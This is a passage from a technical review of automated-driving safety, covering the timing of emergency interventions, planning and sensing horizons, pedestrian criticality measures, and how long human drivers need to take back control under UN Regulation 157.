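*The Safety Shell* bases its decision process on such a measure, the last safe intervention time. This is how long the car can keep following its current plan before it must start an emergency manoeuvre to keep the predicted risk below a set limit. In the tests, the emergency manoeuvre was hard braking along the planned path, so the measure was close to time to brake.

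The design runs two or more complete driving systems side by side, each with its own view of the scene. Every 0.1 seconds, it checks each system's planned trajectory against all of the views. In one simulated test, a pedestrian was about to cross the road. The preferred system placed the pedestrian too far from the road and planned to drive on, while the second system had the position right. With 1.6 seconds left to intervene safely, the car kept to the preferred system's plan, in case that system corrected itself or the second one was mistaken. At 1.5 seconds, the threshold for switching, the car changed to the second system's plan and did not need an emergency stop. If no system had offered a safe plan, the car would have braked hard at 0.4 seconds.

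The time-to-brake formula explains why the switch comes so early. At 72 km/h, a car braking at 3.5 m/s² must start braking 1.6 seconds earlier than one braking at 8 m/s². A car that switches 1.6 seconds before the last moment for braking at 8 m/s² therefore needs to brake at only 3.5 m/s².

Waiting a little also limits the harm from false alarms. When the second system falsely detected a pedestrian in the car's lane, a simpler design that brakes for any predicted collision decelerated at up to 8 m/s², compared with 0.2 m/s² for the Safety Shell.

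Brakes need 0.3 seconds to take effect, so the final threshold of 0.4 seconds leaves only 0.1 seconds for everything else. If the sensor data are already 0.3 seconds old and the software does not correct for their age, the car starts to brake too late.

### When other road users do something unexpected

All these measures depend on predicting what other road users will do. In another test of the Safety Shell, a vehicle in the next lane moved into the car's path, but the software predicted that the vehicle would slow down and stop. A car with a single driving system crashed in 78% of the runs. With two systems, the car never crashed if only one made this error, but crashed in 72% of the runs if both did. When both systems failed to detect a pedestrian or vehicle, every run ended in a crash. The last safe intervention time gave no warning in those runs, because it is infinite when the software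 predicts no danger.

Adding a third system prevented all these crashes, but the researchers had kept that system free of errors. Real driving systems may make the same errors as each other, and the researchers know of no way to measure how much two systems differ.

Pedestrians are especially hard to predict because they can stop or turn within a step. In the opening example, the software would have predicted no collision while the pedestrian stood on the kerb, so the time-to-react was infinite. One step later it was 0.8 seconds, and a measure that drops this suddenly cannot give early warning.

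*Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (Gamerdinger, Schwarzenberger and colleagues, 2026) used data from simulated accidents to test how well existing measures identify the pedestrians that a car must not overlook. Time to collision was almost always right when it marked a pedestrian as critical, but it found only 3% of the critical ones.

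Their own measure, which is also meant for cyclists, allows for sudden changes of direction. It uses a zone around each pedestrian that covers everywhere the person could reach at a fast walk of 2.8 metres per second. The zone is shifted slightly forward because turning back takes time. A pedestrian counts as critical if this zone overlaps the area the car could reach, or if the person is already on the road within twice the car's braking distance.

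| Measure | Share of critical pedestrians found | Share of its alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Time to collision | 3% | 99% |
| Best older measure (a set of safe-distance rules) | 28% | 61% |
| Gamerdinger and colleagues | 45% | 96% |

This is a clear improvement, but the new measure still misses more than half of the critical pedestrians. The comparison may favour it, because Gamerdinger and colleagues labelled pedestrians as critical partly by drawing a similar zone around them. They report no separate results for cyclists. They also trained a statistical model that found 94% of critical road users of all kinds, but they chose its alarm threshold using the test data, which makes the result look better than it would on new data. Both methods only identify which road users the car should watch and don't calculate how much time is left.

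Allowing for every possible movement also has drawbacks. In one of Kaul and colleagues' examples, the worst-case time to collision stayed between 1 and 2 seconds even after both vehicles had stopped, because either could in theory have driven off again. A car with half a second of latency cannot drive faster than 20 km/h if it must always be able to stop for a pedestrian stepping out 5 metres ahead. On a street with busy pavements, it can go faster only if its software is built on the assumption that most people will stay on the kerb.

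## How far ahead must an automated vehicle sense and plan?

A safe plan must cover both the reaction and the stop, which together take 2.5 seconds for the car in the opening example. Kousik and colleagues prove that a horizon of this length is enough if the obstacles stand still and the sensors reach somewhat farther than the planned path.

### The horizon theorem

The theorem relates four times:

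- τ_plan is the longest the car needs to process its sensor data and calculate a new trajectory. The car replans at this interval.
- τ_stop is the longest stopping time at any speed the car may drive.
- T is the planning horizon.
- T_sense is the sensing horizon, in seconds of travel at the car's top speed.

Suppose the car starts with a safe trajectory of length T. It will then always have a safe trajectory to follow, provided that:

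τ_plan + τ_stop ≤ T

T + τ_plan ≤ T_sense

The theorem assumes that obstacles stand still and come into view only at the edge of the sensor range. It also assumes that τ_plan has a known upper limit, and that the car can brake to a stop along any path it is following and stay stopped as long as necessary. τ_plan replaces the reaction time but doesn't include the delay in the brakes.

The proof starts when the car is following a checked trajectory and begins to calculate the next one. It considers how soon the car could reach each obstacle at top speed. For a car at 50 km/h that brakes at 7 m/s² and has a τ_plan of 0.3 seconds, T is 2.3 seconds and T_sense is 2.6 seconds. There are three cases:

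1. The car could reach the obstacle within 2.3 seconds. The current trajectory already avoids it, because the software has checked that trajectory to its end.
2. The car could reach the obstacle in 2.3 to 2.6 seconds. The sensors detect it, but the current trajectory ends before it. When the calculation finishes, the obstacle is still at least 2.0 seconds away, which is the stopping time. The car can switch to a new trajectory that avoids the obstacle or, if the software has found none, stop in front of it.
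3. The car needs more than 2.6 seconds to reach the obstacle, so the sensors may not detect it yet. After 0.3 seconds it is still more than 2.3 seconds away. If it has come into range by then, the next calculation includes it and the second case applies.

The same argument holds for every later calculation. If the sensors reached only as far as the plan, 2.3 seconds ahead, an obstacle could come into view just after one calculation started and be 2.0 seconds away when the next began. By the end of that calculation it would be 1.7 seconds away, less than the proof requires.

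Kousik and colleagues tested the method in 1,000 simulated runs with a small vehicle and up to ten obstacles. The vehicle never crashed, reached its goal in 82% of the runs, and made an emergency stop in 15%. However, the software could not keep to its limit of 0.5 seconds per calculation. Checking the obstacles alone took up to 3 seconds, so they paused the simulated world while the software finished. A real vehicle would have had to brake whenever it missed the limit, so it would have been safe but would often have stopped unnecessarily.

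### From seconds to metres

The table applies the theorem to a car braking at 7 m/s². A τ_plan of 1.5 seconds equals Green's reaction time for a surprised driver and is close to the worst-case delay of the slower driving models.

| Speed | τ_plan | Planning horizon | Sensing horizon | Sensing distance | Stopping distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 0.3 s | 2.3 s | 2.6 s | 36 m | 18 m |
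| 50 km/h | 1.5 s | 3.5 s | 5.0 s | 69 m | 35 m |
| 110 km/h | 0.3 s | 4.7 s | 5.0 s | 152 m | 76 m |
| 110 km/h | 1.5 s | 5.9 s | 7.4 s | 225 m | 113 m |

The sensing horizon includes the delay twice, while the planning horizon includes it only once. At 110 km/h, making the computer a tenth of a second faster therefore shortens the distance the vehicle must sense ahead by about 6 metres.

The sensing distance in each row is twice the stopping distance, which adds 18 metres in the first row. About 4 of those metres allow for an obstacle that appears just after a calculation has begun, because the car drives on for up to 0.3 seconds before the next calculation can include it. The other 14 arise because the horizon in the theorem is measured in seconds at top speed. This gives 28 metres for the 2 seconds of braking, although the car covers only 14 as it slows.

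### Is the theorem's horizon a true minimum?

Kousik and colleagues call their result a lower bound on the horizon, but more precisely it is the shortest horizon for which their proof works. A car that meets the two conditions is safe under the theorem's assumptions, but a car that doesn't meet them may be safe too.

The group used this in a later paper, *Bridging the gap between safety and real-time performance in receding-horizon trajectory design* (Kousik, Vaskov and colleagues, 2020), for a two-wheeled Segway robot that drives at up to 1.25 metres per second. The robot has a τ_plan of 0.5 seconds and takes about 1.5 seconds to stop, so the theorem requires a horizon of 2 seconds. At full speed it would cover 2.5 metres in that time, but it needs at most 0.625 metres to brake. They therefore shortened the horizon to 1 second. In that time the robot covers 1.25 metres at full speed, half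 of it during the calculation, which leaves exactly the 0.625 metres it needs to brake.

This works because the obstacles stand still. A stretch of floor that is free now will still be free when the braking robot gets there, so the plan has to cover the robot's stopping distance but not the time it takes to stop. While braking, the robot must also stay within the area that the software has checked, which matters if it is turning.

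For a car, the shorter horizon is τ_plan plus the braking distance divided by the speed. If the car brakes at a constant rate, the second term is v/(2a), half the stopping time v/a. With a τ_plan of 0.3 seconds, the planning horizon at 50 km/h falls from 2.3 to 1.3 seconds and the sensing distance from 36 to 22 metres. At 110 km/h, the planning horizon falls from 4.7 to 2.5 seconds and the sensing distance from 152 to 85 metres.

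*Guaranteed Safe Reachability-based Trajectory Design for a High-Fidelity Model* applies the shorter horizon to a detailed simulation of a passenger car. At 11 metres per second (40 km/h), with a τ_plan of 0.5 seconds and a braking distance of 15.4 metres, the horizon is 1.9 seconds. If the car brakes at a constant rate, the original theorem would require 3.3 seconds.

The simulated car drove a lap of each of ten tracks, with 20 stationary obstacles per track, at up to 15 metres per second without crashing or having to stop. Two other planners had the same limit of 0.5 seconds per calculation. One completed 13% of the track on average and crashed once, because it did not always have a braking trajectory ready. The other never finished a calculation in time and stopped safely on all ten tracks. Without the limit, this second planner completed every lap, but one of its calculations took 73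 seconds.

If an obstacle blocks the whole road, changing the planning horizon cannot shorten the distance the car travels while it reacts and brakes, so a bound in metres is firmer than one in seconds. At 50 km/h with a reaction delay of 0.3 seconds, that distance is 18 metres.

### Moving road users and slow brakes

The theorem's guarantee does not cover the pedestrian in the opening example, who stepped into the lane 25 metres ahead. The theorem assumes that no obstacle first appears inside the sensor range, which must be at least 36 metres at 50 km/h.

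The shorter horizon is also unsafe when obstacles move. At full speed, a car may clear a stretch of road before another road user enters it, but if the car brakes, it may still be there a second later when the other arrives. *Towards Provably Not-at-Fault Control of Autonomous Robots in Arbitrary Dynamic Environments* therefore includes a stop in every plan. Each trajectory has a driving phase, a braking phase and a standstill phase, and the software compares all three with the predicted positions of other road users at the same moments. If it finds no new trajectory in time, the vehicle carries out the rest of the old one, which ends in a stop.

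The sensors must also reach further because an oncoming vehicle is moving towards the car. The required distance is (T + τ_plan) multiplied by the sum of the two vehicles' top speeds, plus a small margin for position errors. If oncoming traffic drives as fast as the car, the sensing distance for a τ_plan of 0.3 seconds doubles to 72 metres at 50 km/h and 303 metres at 110 km/h.

Even then, nobody can rule out a collision, because a car surrounded by others on a motorway cannot escape if one of them steers into it. The paper therefore guarantees only that the vehicle will not be at fault, and defines a stationary vehicle as never at fault. This definition is lenient toward a car that stops abruptly in front of another. A stricter one could require the car to leave others enough room to brake, but it would need an assumption about their reaction times.

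The guarantee also depends on predictions that include everything other road users might do, and broader predictions leave less road for the car. *RADIUS* (Liu, Adu and colleagues, 2023) allows a small risk instead. Each of its plans also ends in braking to a standstill, but the software may choose any plan whose calculated collision risk is below a limit the user sets.

Any delay before the brakes respond lengthens the horizon for every kind of obstacle. The passenger-car simulation assumes that brakes respond immediately, and its designers note that any delay must be added to T. With Green's delay of 0.3 seconds, the horizon at 50 km/h grows from 2.3 to 2.6 seconds, and the sensing distance for a stationary obstacle grows from 36 to 40 metres.

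### Ending the plan in a safe state

A car doesn't have to plan all the way to a standstill if it can show that its plan ends in a safe state. In *Efficient Computation of Invariably Safe States for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, Pek and Althoff define a state as invariably safe if the car can avoid collisions indefinitely from then on. They start with a state that is clearly safe, standing still behind a vehicle that has stopped in the same lane, and work backwards to the positions and speeds from which the car can reach it.

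Calculating all such states would take too long, so their software uses two simple tests that find most of them. A state passes if the car is far enough behind the vehicle ahead to stop when that vehicle brakes fully. It also passes if the car has room to swerve into the next lane and would be at a safe distance from the traffic there. Computing time grows only in proportion to the number of road users.

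For the first test, the safe distance is:

v²/(2a) − v_f²/(2a_f) + t·v

Here v_f and a_f are the speed and maximum braking of the vehicle in front, and t is the car's reaction time. Suppose a car at 110 km/h follows a lorry at 80 km/h, and both can brake at 7 m/s². The safe distance is 41 metres for a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and 77 metres for 1.5 seconds. If a plan ends with the car at least that far behind the lorry, it can be 3.5 seconds long, as in Pek and Althoff's example, instead of the 4.7 or 5.9 seconds the theorem requires.

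The reaction time therefore now lengthens the gap instead of the plan. The sensors still need to reach just as far, because Pek and Althoff place imaginary stationary obstacles at the edge of the car's view, and the car must always be able to stop within the distance it can see.

Safety "without any time limit" also depends on what other road users do. If the lorry crashes into the back of a queue, it stops much more abruptly than its brakes would allow, and 41 metres may not be enough. Pek and Althoff argue that the car would not be accountable for such a collision, because the other driver broke the traffic rules.

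### Keeping an emergency manoeuvre ready

A car can also follow a long plan that might become unsafe, as long as it always has a safe way out. Magdici, Ye and Althoff, in *Determining the Maximum Time Horizon for Vehicles to Safely Follow a Trajectory*, calculate how long it can do so:

1. The software plans a long trajectory based on what other drivers will most likely do.
2. It works out all the road that they could occupy if they obey the traffic rules, and finds how long the trajectory stays clear of it.
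3. It finds the latest moment at which the car could brake fully and stop before that time runs out. Until then, the car can certainly follow the trajectory.
4. It searches for a still later moment from which another emergency manoeuvre, such as braking while steering, would avoid all the road that others could occupy.

The car follows its trajectory until the moment found in step 4 and keeps the emergency manoeuvre ready. Meanwhile, the software uses new sensor data to look for a later moment.

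Magdici and colleagues tested this with recorded traffic from a Los Angeles freeway. In one scenario, the car was travelling at 16 metres per second, 18 metres behind a vehicle travelling at 12. It could follow its trajectory for 2 seconds and, after an update, for another 1.4. An earlier version of the method calculated 95 emergency manoeuvres, one for every tenth of a second, while the new one needed only seven. The intervals became shorter when the car was closer to other vehicles.

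The computer's delay limits this method too. In the example, the software has 1.4 seconds to process new data and find the next manoeuvre. If the software takes longer, the car must carry out the manoeuvre it already has ready.

*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) tests on a real vehicle how far ahead a monitor must predict to switch to a trusted backup controller in time. Ten time steps had seemed enough in simulation. On the real vehicle, one step was too few in every configuration, ten were too few in some, and only 15 kept the vehicle close enough to its path in all of them. A horizon that works in simulation may therefore be too short on the road, where the vehicle doesn't move exactly as its model predicts.

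### How far ahead is it useful to predict?

The theorem covers only safety. In *Prediction Horizon Requirements for Automated Driving*, Muñoz Sánchez, van der Ploeg and colleagues (2024) also measured comfort and travel time. They simulated the most common kind of car-pedestrian collision, in which a pedestrian in plain view crosses from the right. Their 6,600 runs combined three car speeds, 22 prediction horizons from 0 to 20 seconds, and 100 walking speeds. The planner received perfect predictions and planned as far ahead as those predictions reached.

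| Car speed | Shortest horizon without collisions | Horizon with least delay | Horizon with most comfortable braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 0.8 s | 8 s | 10 s |
| 40 km/h | 1.2 s | 7 s | 15 s |
| 50 km/h | 1.6 s | 8 s | 15 s |

The shortest safe horizon made the car slow. At 50 km/h, the pedestrian added 17.5% to the travel time with a horizon of 1.8 seconds but only 9.8% with 8 seconds. A car that detects the conflict early can probably slow down a little and let the pedestrian pass, instead of braking hard and then regaining its speed.

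The best horizon was 11.8 seconds when all speeds were weighted equally and comfort counted as much as travel time. It was 7.9 seconds for a food-delivery vehicle without passengers and 14.8 seconds for a taxi whose passenger is in no hurry. These figures depend on how much weight the designer gives each goal, so they cannot serve as minimum requirements.

The 1.6 seconds needed at 50 km/h is less than the theorem's 2.3 seconds, but the two results don't conflict. At that speed, a collision 1.6 seconds away is 22 metres away, and a car braking at 7 m/s² needs only 14 metres to stop. As in the later work with the Segway, the distance is sufficient even though the stop takes 2 seconds. The shorter horizon for stationary obstacles, 1.3 seconds, is below 1.6 seconds.

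The simulation was also easier than real traffic. The planner received the positions of all road users directly from the simulator, without sensor noise or detection delay. A real car that takes half a second to detect a pedestrian would need a horizon of about 2.1 seconds to start braking at the same point. The pedestrians kept walking, so the car often only had to slow down until they had left its path. The simulation also tested only 100 walking speeds in one kind of encounter, whereas the theorem covers every arrangement of stationary obstacles.

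Perfect predictions matter even more at long horizons. At the average walking speed of 1.34 metres per second, a pedestrian 1.6 seconds from the point of collision is 2 metres away and is probably already stepping into the road. At 11.8 seconds, the pedestrian is 16 metres away and may not yet have decided to cross. No software can reliably predict that decision, so very long horizons are likely to help less in practice than they would with perfect predictions.

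### When looking further ahead makes driving worse

The same simulations show a drawback of long horizons, which is that longer plans take more computing. Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues set the planner to produce 20 trajectories a second, but at 50 km/h the rate fell noticeably with horizons above 5 seconds. With a 20-second horizon, it dropped below ten a second, and the car's acceleration oscillated, which made the braking uncomfortable. The best horizons they found therefore depend partly on their desktop computer, and longer ones might have worked better on a faster machine.

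Predictions also become less accurate the further ahead they reach. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework Combining Inductive and Deductive Reasoning for Autonomous Driving Planning* (2026) reports that an existing driving model's planning errors and collision rate rose steeply at 5 and 6 seconds ahead. Forcing the planned path to obey a simple model of how a car moves cut the average error between 4 and 6 seconds by 30.5% and the collision rate by 55.5%. The problem therefore came partly from the model's own trajectories, which engineers can improve, and not only from the unpredictability of other people.

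*HaM-World* (2026) measured how the planning horizon affected both planning time and results in four control tasks unrelated to driving. The best horizon was between 6 and 14 steps. With 20 steps, planning took three to five times as long as with the standard setting, and results were worse in three of the four tasks, by 9% to 86%. The software replanned at every step, so it never needed an accurate forecast 20 steps ahead.

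Frequent replanning limits the harm from a poor forecast. In traffic simulated by *RiskFlow* (2026), the score for realistic driving fell from 0.74 when vehicles replanned every second to 0.54 when they replanned every 5 seconds, as errors accumulated and vehicles drifted or left the road.

Designers sometimes shorten the horizon so that the area other vehicles could reach in that time does not block the road, but Da objects that this makes the car's behaviour depend on a delicately tuned number. He would keep the long horizon and plan a separate response to each possible future.

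A very slow planner needs a long horizon. *Steins;Gate Drive* (2026) uses a large language model that takes several seconds to plan, so the car drives on a forecast prepared in advance. With a 1-second forecast, the planner was about 3 seconds behind the car. The lag disappeared once each forecast lasted until the next one was ready, which took a forecast of somewhere between 2 and 4 seconds. With longer forecasts, the car drove on older decisions and became more cautious. Its speed fell from 73 km/h with a 1-second forecast to 50 km/h with a 12-second forecast, and it had no collisions at any setting.

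### Horizons in current research

According to Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues, developers often choose a horizon based on how long the recordings in a dataset are, or on what earlier papers used. The popular datasets they list, published between 2007 and 2022, have horizons of 3 to 8 seconds. Recent driving models still use the same range. *Not All History Helps* (2026), for example, scores its model at 1 to 6 seconds on nuScenes, a dataset from 2019.

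The table compares these horizons with the theorem. It lists the highest speed at which each one covers a 0.5-second delay and a complete stop, on a dry road (7 m/s²) and a slippery one (3 m/s²).

| Horizon | Where researchers use it | Dry road | Slippery road |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 s | Argoverse dataset | 63 km/h | 27 km/h |
| 5 s | highD motorway dataset, MPCFormer | 113 km/h | 49 km/h |
| 6 s | nuScenes, Conrad and Schildbach's motorway planner | 139 km/h | 59 km/h |
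| 8 s | Waymo Open Motion Dataset | 189 km/h | 81 km/h |
| 10 s | urban systems that Da described in 2022 | 239 km/h | 103 km/h |

On a dry road, even a 3-second planning horizon is enough for most city streets, and 6 seconds is enough for Conrad and Schildbach's planner at 130 km/h. On a slippery road, 5 seconds is barely enough for a city street. A car with a fixed horizon must therefore slow down when grip is poor, even if its sensors have enough range.

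The theorem requires the car to have checked only this much of its path, but developers have other reasons to make it look further ahead. *OWMDrive* (2026) tested how much predicted images of the future scene improve a planner. Without them, the planner's trajectories were on average 0.57 metres from the path a human driver had taken. With 2 seconds of prediction, the average distance fell to 0.35 metres and the collision rate fell from 0.08% to 0.06%. The results improved again with 3 seconds, the longest setting tested, so the most useful horizon may be even longer.

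A long horizon in a benchmark doesn't make a plan safe in the theorem's sense. The theorem assumes a trajectory that is certain to avoid every obstacle, while a driving model's trajectory only usually avoids them. On a variant of nuScenes, the model in *Not All History Helps* had an average collision rate of 1.49% over horizons of 1 to 6 seconds, about half that of the model it was compared with. The collision rate also doesn't measure whether the car could still stop partway along its trajectory if another road user did something unexpected. To ensure that it could, the software needs a separate check, such as requiring a braking phase in every plan or keeping an emergency manoeuvre ready.

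## How long does a person need to take back control?

A Level 3 car must predict that it will reach the limit of its abilities early enough for a person who may be watching a film to take over. In experiments, people take about 2.7 seconds on average to do so, compared with Green's estimate of 1.5 seconds for a surprised driver who is already watching the road. When nothing is urgent, some people take more than 20 seconds.

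### From the request to steady driving

A takeover has five parts, which can overlap:

1. **Looking up:** the person notices the request and looks at the road.
2. **Hands and feet:** they put down whatever they are holding and reach for the wheel and pedals.
3. **Understanding the scene:** they work out what is wrong and what to do about it.
4. **First action:** they begin to brake or steer.
5. **Stable control:** the car is back on a safe path at a safe distance from others.

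Most studies measure one interval, from the takeover request to the driver's first action. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 articles, found that researchers disagree about when this interval ends. An international standard ends it at "the start of manual driving". Some researchers take this to mean hands on the wheel, while others require a deliberate input, typically 2 degrees of steering or 10% of the brake pedal's travel. Liang and colleagues prefer the deliberate input, because the time people take to get their hands and feet in place hardly varies between situations.

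### What a single glance provides

Researchers at MIT studied only how people understand the scene. *Rapid Holistic Perception and Evasion of Road Hazards* (Wolfe, Seppelt and colleagues, 2020) measures how long someone who has just looked up must see the road to recognise a hazard. According to MIT News' *Study measures how fast humans react to road hazards*, the 49 participants watched snippets of dashcam video, with a burst of visual noise before and after each one. In one test they pressed a toy brake if they had seen a hazard and a toy accelerator if they had not. In another they turned a toy wheel left or right to avoid the hazard. The next snippet was shorter after a correct answer and longer after a wrong one.

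| Age | Viewing time to detect a hazard | Viewing time to choose a direction |
|---|---|---|
| 20 to 25 | 220 ms | 388 ms |
| 55 to 69 | 403 ms | 605 ms |

The MIT study's figures of 390 to 600 milliseconds are the times for choosing a direction, though people often quote them as the time to "detect and react". The study didn't time any physical action, such as looking up from a phone or turning a wheel. Rosenberg, McGlashan and colleagues (2026) cite the study in *Ad hoc categorization of hazards is no slower than basic level categorization* and caution that reaction times mix perception, decision and movement. That caution applies less to the MIT figures because they are the lengths of the videos, which also means they exclude any thinking the participants did after the video ended.

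The figures are therefore a lower limit on one part of a takeover. In the opening example, which left 0.8 seconds to react, an older driver would have needed three quarters of that time just to see enough to choose a direction.

### The 2019 meta-analysis

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) is the largest collection of takeover times. It combines 129 studies from 2000 to 2018, with 4,556 participants and 520 average takeover times for different conditions. The mean of these averages was 2.72 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds. They ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, and the longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown.

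The standard deviation describes how much the averages differed between conditions, so it understates the differences between people. To find out what causes the variation, Zhang and colleagues compared pairs of conditions within the same experiment:

| Condition | Change in mean takeover time | Studies |
|---|---|---|
| More time available | +1.35 s | six or more |
| Holding a phone or other device | +1.33 s | six or more |
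| Watching or reading something hands-free | +0.29 s | six or more |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s | six or more |
| Eyes closed beforehand | +1.19 s | five or fewer |
| Other traffic nearby | +0.49 s | five or fewer |
| Sound or vibration instead of a visual signal only | −1.41 s | five or fewer |

People take longer to take over when they have more time, just as Summala found for braking. They use the extra time to check the mirrors and adjust their seat, so a long takeover time in an unhurried situation does not mean they could not have been quicker. In a statistical model of all 520 averages, the estimated takeover time was 2.15 seconds for an urgent request with a sound, made to someone looking at a mounted screen. The estimate rose to 2.71 seconds if the person held a device and to 3.43 seconds if there was no urgency. For Level 2 systems, whose drivers are supposed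 to watch the road, it fell to 1.62 seconds, which is close to Green's figure for a surprised driver.

Age had no consistent effect on takeover time, although the older people in the MIT study needed nearly twice as long to detect a hazard. The two results are compatible because that difference was only about 0.2 seconds, and movement takes up much of a takeover. Zhang and colleagues add that older drivers may be more cautious and take over promptly even when they could wait.

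These averages are a weak basis for a safety limit. Only five of the 129 studies used a real car. Many participants took over several times, and practice made them faster. The averages also leave out people who never responded, which makes takeover look quicker than it is. Zhang and colleagues say their analysis cannot show how much time is safe.

Takeovers in real cars can be faster. Liang and colleagues calculate an average of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 cases reported by four manufacturers. Manufacturers' test cars usually have trained drivers who watch the road, which may explain much of the difference. In an experiment without any urgency, Eriksson and Stanton recorded times from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds.

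### How much time should the car allow?

The time budget, which is the time between the request and the moment the car reaches its limit, has to cover slow responders as well as average ones. In an experiment that Liang and colleagues list, older drivers who had been reading took 4.33 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.84. If their times followed a log-normal distribution, one in twenty would need more than 7.8 seconds and one in a hundred more than 10.

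The budget must also leave time to act after the takeover. Liang and colleagues divide it into two parts:

time budget = takeover time + buffer

Across ten experiments, the recommended time budgets averaged 2.65 seconds of takeover time plus a 6.00-second buffer. These averages partly reflect which budgets the researchers chose to test. In eight of the 11 experiments that Liang and colleagues list, the recommended budget was at least as long as the longest one tested, so a longer one might have done better. More direct evidence comes from a study that compared buffers of 3, 4, 5 and 6 seconds. The shortest buffer that kept collisions below a set rate was 4 seconds.

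Time budgets can also be too long. If the request comes long before any visible reason for it, drivers may take it for a false alarm and ignore it. In one study, 7 seconds was judged suitable at 100 to 130 km/h but too long at 80 km/h. Preferences also differ, and older participants in another study preferred 45 seconds to 15. Liang and colleagues therefore want cars to predict each driver's takeover time and set the budget accordingly. This can work only if the car identifies the limit early enough to choose when to request a takeover.

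### What UN Regulation 157 requires

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) applies to cars that keep their lane without supervision on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists, where a barrier separates the two directions of traffic. The United Nations brought the regulation into force in January 2021 with a limit of 60 km/h, and an amendment in 2023 raised the limit to 130. The regulation calls the takeover request a transition demand, which works as follows:

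1. **Start:** For an event known in advance, such as a motorway exit, the demand must come early enough for the car to stop before the event even if nobody responds. For unplanned events, such as roadworks or missing lane markings, it must come as soon as the car detects them.
2. **Meanwhile:** The car keeps driving. It may slow down but may not stop unless the situation requires it. Any film or game on the car's own screens must switch off.
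3. **After 4 seconds at the latest:** The warning becomes stronger and includes vibration or another signal the driver can feel.
4. **After 10 seconds at the earliest:** If the driver has not taken over, the car begins a minimum risk manoeuvre. It switches on the hazard lights and brakes to a standstill, normally at no more than 4 m/s². A car approved for more than 60 km/h must be able to change lanes during this manoeuvre to reach a safer place to stop.

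The car must wait at least 10 seconds before beginning the manoeuvre, but after a severe failure it may begin at once. It remains responsible for driving throughout. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement 5 to the 01 series of amendments* (2026) would exempt lane-keeping systems approved under the separate UN regulation on automated driving systems from these rules.

### Ten seconds at 130 km/h

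At 130 km/h, a car travels 36 metres every second. The table compares the distances involved if it holds that speed until it brakes.

| | Distance |
|---|---|
| Average takeover time of 2.72 s | 98 m |
| 10 s of waiting for the driver | 361 m |
| Stop at 4 m/s² afterwards | 163 m |
| Total if nobody responds | 524 m |
| Sensor range that the horizon theorem requires, with a computing delay of 0.3 s | 208 m |
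| Emergency stop by the car at 7 m/s², with a latency of 0.5 s | 111 m |

The car has to announce a motorway exit at least 524 metres, or 19 seconds, in advance. Its sensors don't reach that far in this example, but its map can supply the exit's location. An obstacle that appears at the edge of the sensor range is less than 6 seconds away, so the car would hit it before the 10 seconds were over. If the car itself brakes for the obstacle, it stops with almost 100 metres to spare.

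Regulation 157 therefore makes the car responsible for handling sudden hazards. If avoiding a collision requires braking at 5 m/s² or more, the car must carry out an emergency manoeuvre, with full braking if necessary. It may delay returning control to the driver until the danger has passed.

In an unplanned event, the car may have to brake to give the driver enough time to take over. Suppose it detects roadworks 208 metres ahead that it cannot drive through. To give the driver the full 10 seconds before it reaches the roadworks, it would have to start braking immediately at about 3 m/s², and would arrive at 20 km/h. Braking like this is uncomfortable and may surprise the traffic behind.

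### A fast response can be a poor one

The first press of the brake shows that the person has begun to act, but not that the action is right. In a 2013 experiment by Gold and colleagues, drivers given 5 seconds to take over did so in 2.10 seconds on average, and those given 7 seconds took 2.89. Zhang and colleagues list this experiment among several in which drivers under time pressure responded fast but braked or steered dangerously hard. Designing a system to minimize takeover time could therefore make takeovers worse.

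*Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) presents 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers of Level 2 cars, recorded in ordinary traffic. It analyses the 6,206 in which the driver went on following the lane or the car ahead. These drivers usually received no request to take over, so the recordings contain no takeover time in the usual sense. In 65.6% of the takeovers with braking or steering, the driver began to act before the system switched off, typically by less than a tenth of a second.

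In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing on a vehicle ahead when the system switched off. In 78.5% of these, the minimum time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the system switched off. Most of the drivers were already acting, so this figure is not a reaction time. It also depends on how hard they braked and what the vehicle ahead did.

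Some of this decline is unavoidable. If a car is 40 metres behind another and closing at 10 metres per second, the time to collision is 4 seconds. It keeps falling until the driver brakes at least 2.5 m/s² harder than the vehicle ahead, and drivers need time to build up that much braking. Wang and Zhou estimate that half of the closing conflicts were over within 2.1 seconds, but about a quarter lasted more than 5 seconds. They can't tell whether the assistance system would have done better if it had stayed on. The drivers in their study were supposed to be watching the road, so a person who has been watching a film may well need longer to recover.

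### Do better alerts and driver monitoring help?

People respond much faster to a request with sound or vibration than to a visual signal alone, and Regulation 157 already requires sound or vibration. Refining the alerts further gains little. Alerts that indicate the direction of the hazard did not shorten the average takeover time, although Zhang and colleagues suggest that such alerts could still improve how well people respond. They expect larger gains from training drivers, keeping handheld devices out of use wherever takeovers can be urgent, and giving people more time by using longer-range sensors.

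Monitoring can detect that a driver is unfit to take over before the car needs them to. Regulation 157 requires at least two signs of availability, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, within the last 30 seconds. If they are missing, the car warns the driver and must issue a transition demand within another 15 seconds. In the slowest case the rule allows, a driver who falls asleep could go 30 seconds without a warning and receive the demand after 45 seconds, by which time a car at 130 km/h has travelled 1.6 kilometres. The car must also check that the driver is attentive, for example by the direction of their gaze, before it accepts a hand on the wheel as a response to the demand.

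Eyes on the road and hands on the wheel are only weak signs of a safe takeover, according to Sun, Wang and colleagues (April 2026). Their paper, *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving*, presents a computer model that predicts how well a person will drive in the first seconds after taking over. The simulated driver misjudges distances, is wary of objects that grow quickly in view, and acts with a delay. The software adjusts the strength of each trait to match the real driver's steering and braking, then simulates what that driver will do next. The car could step in if the predicted driving looks dangerous.

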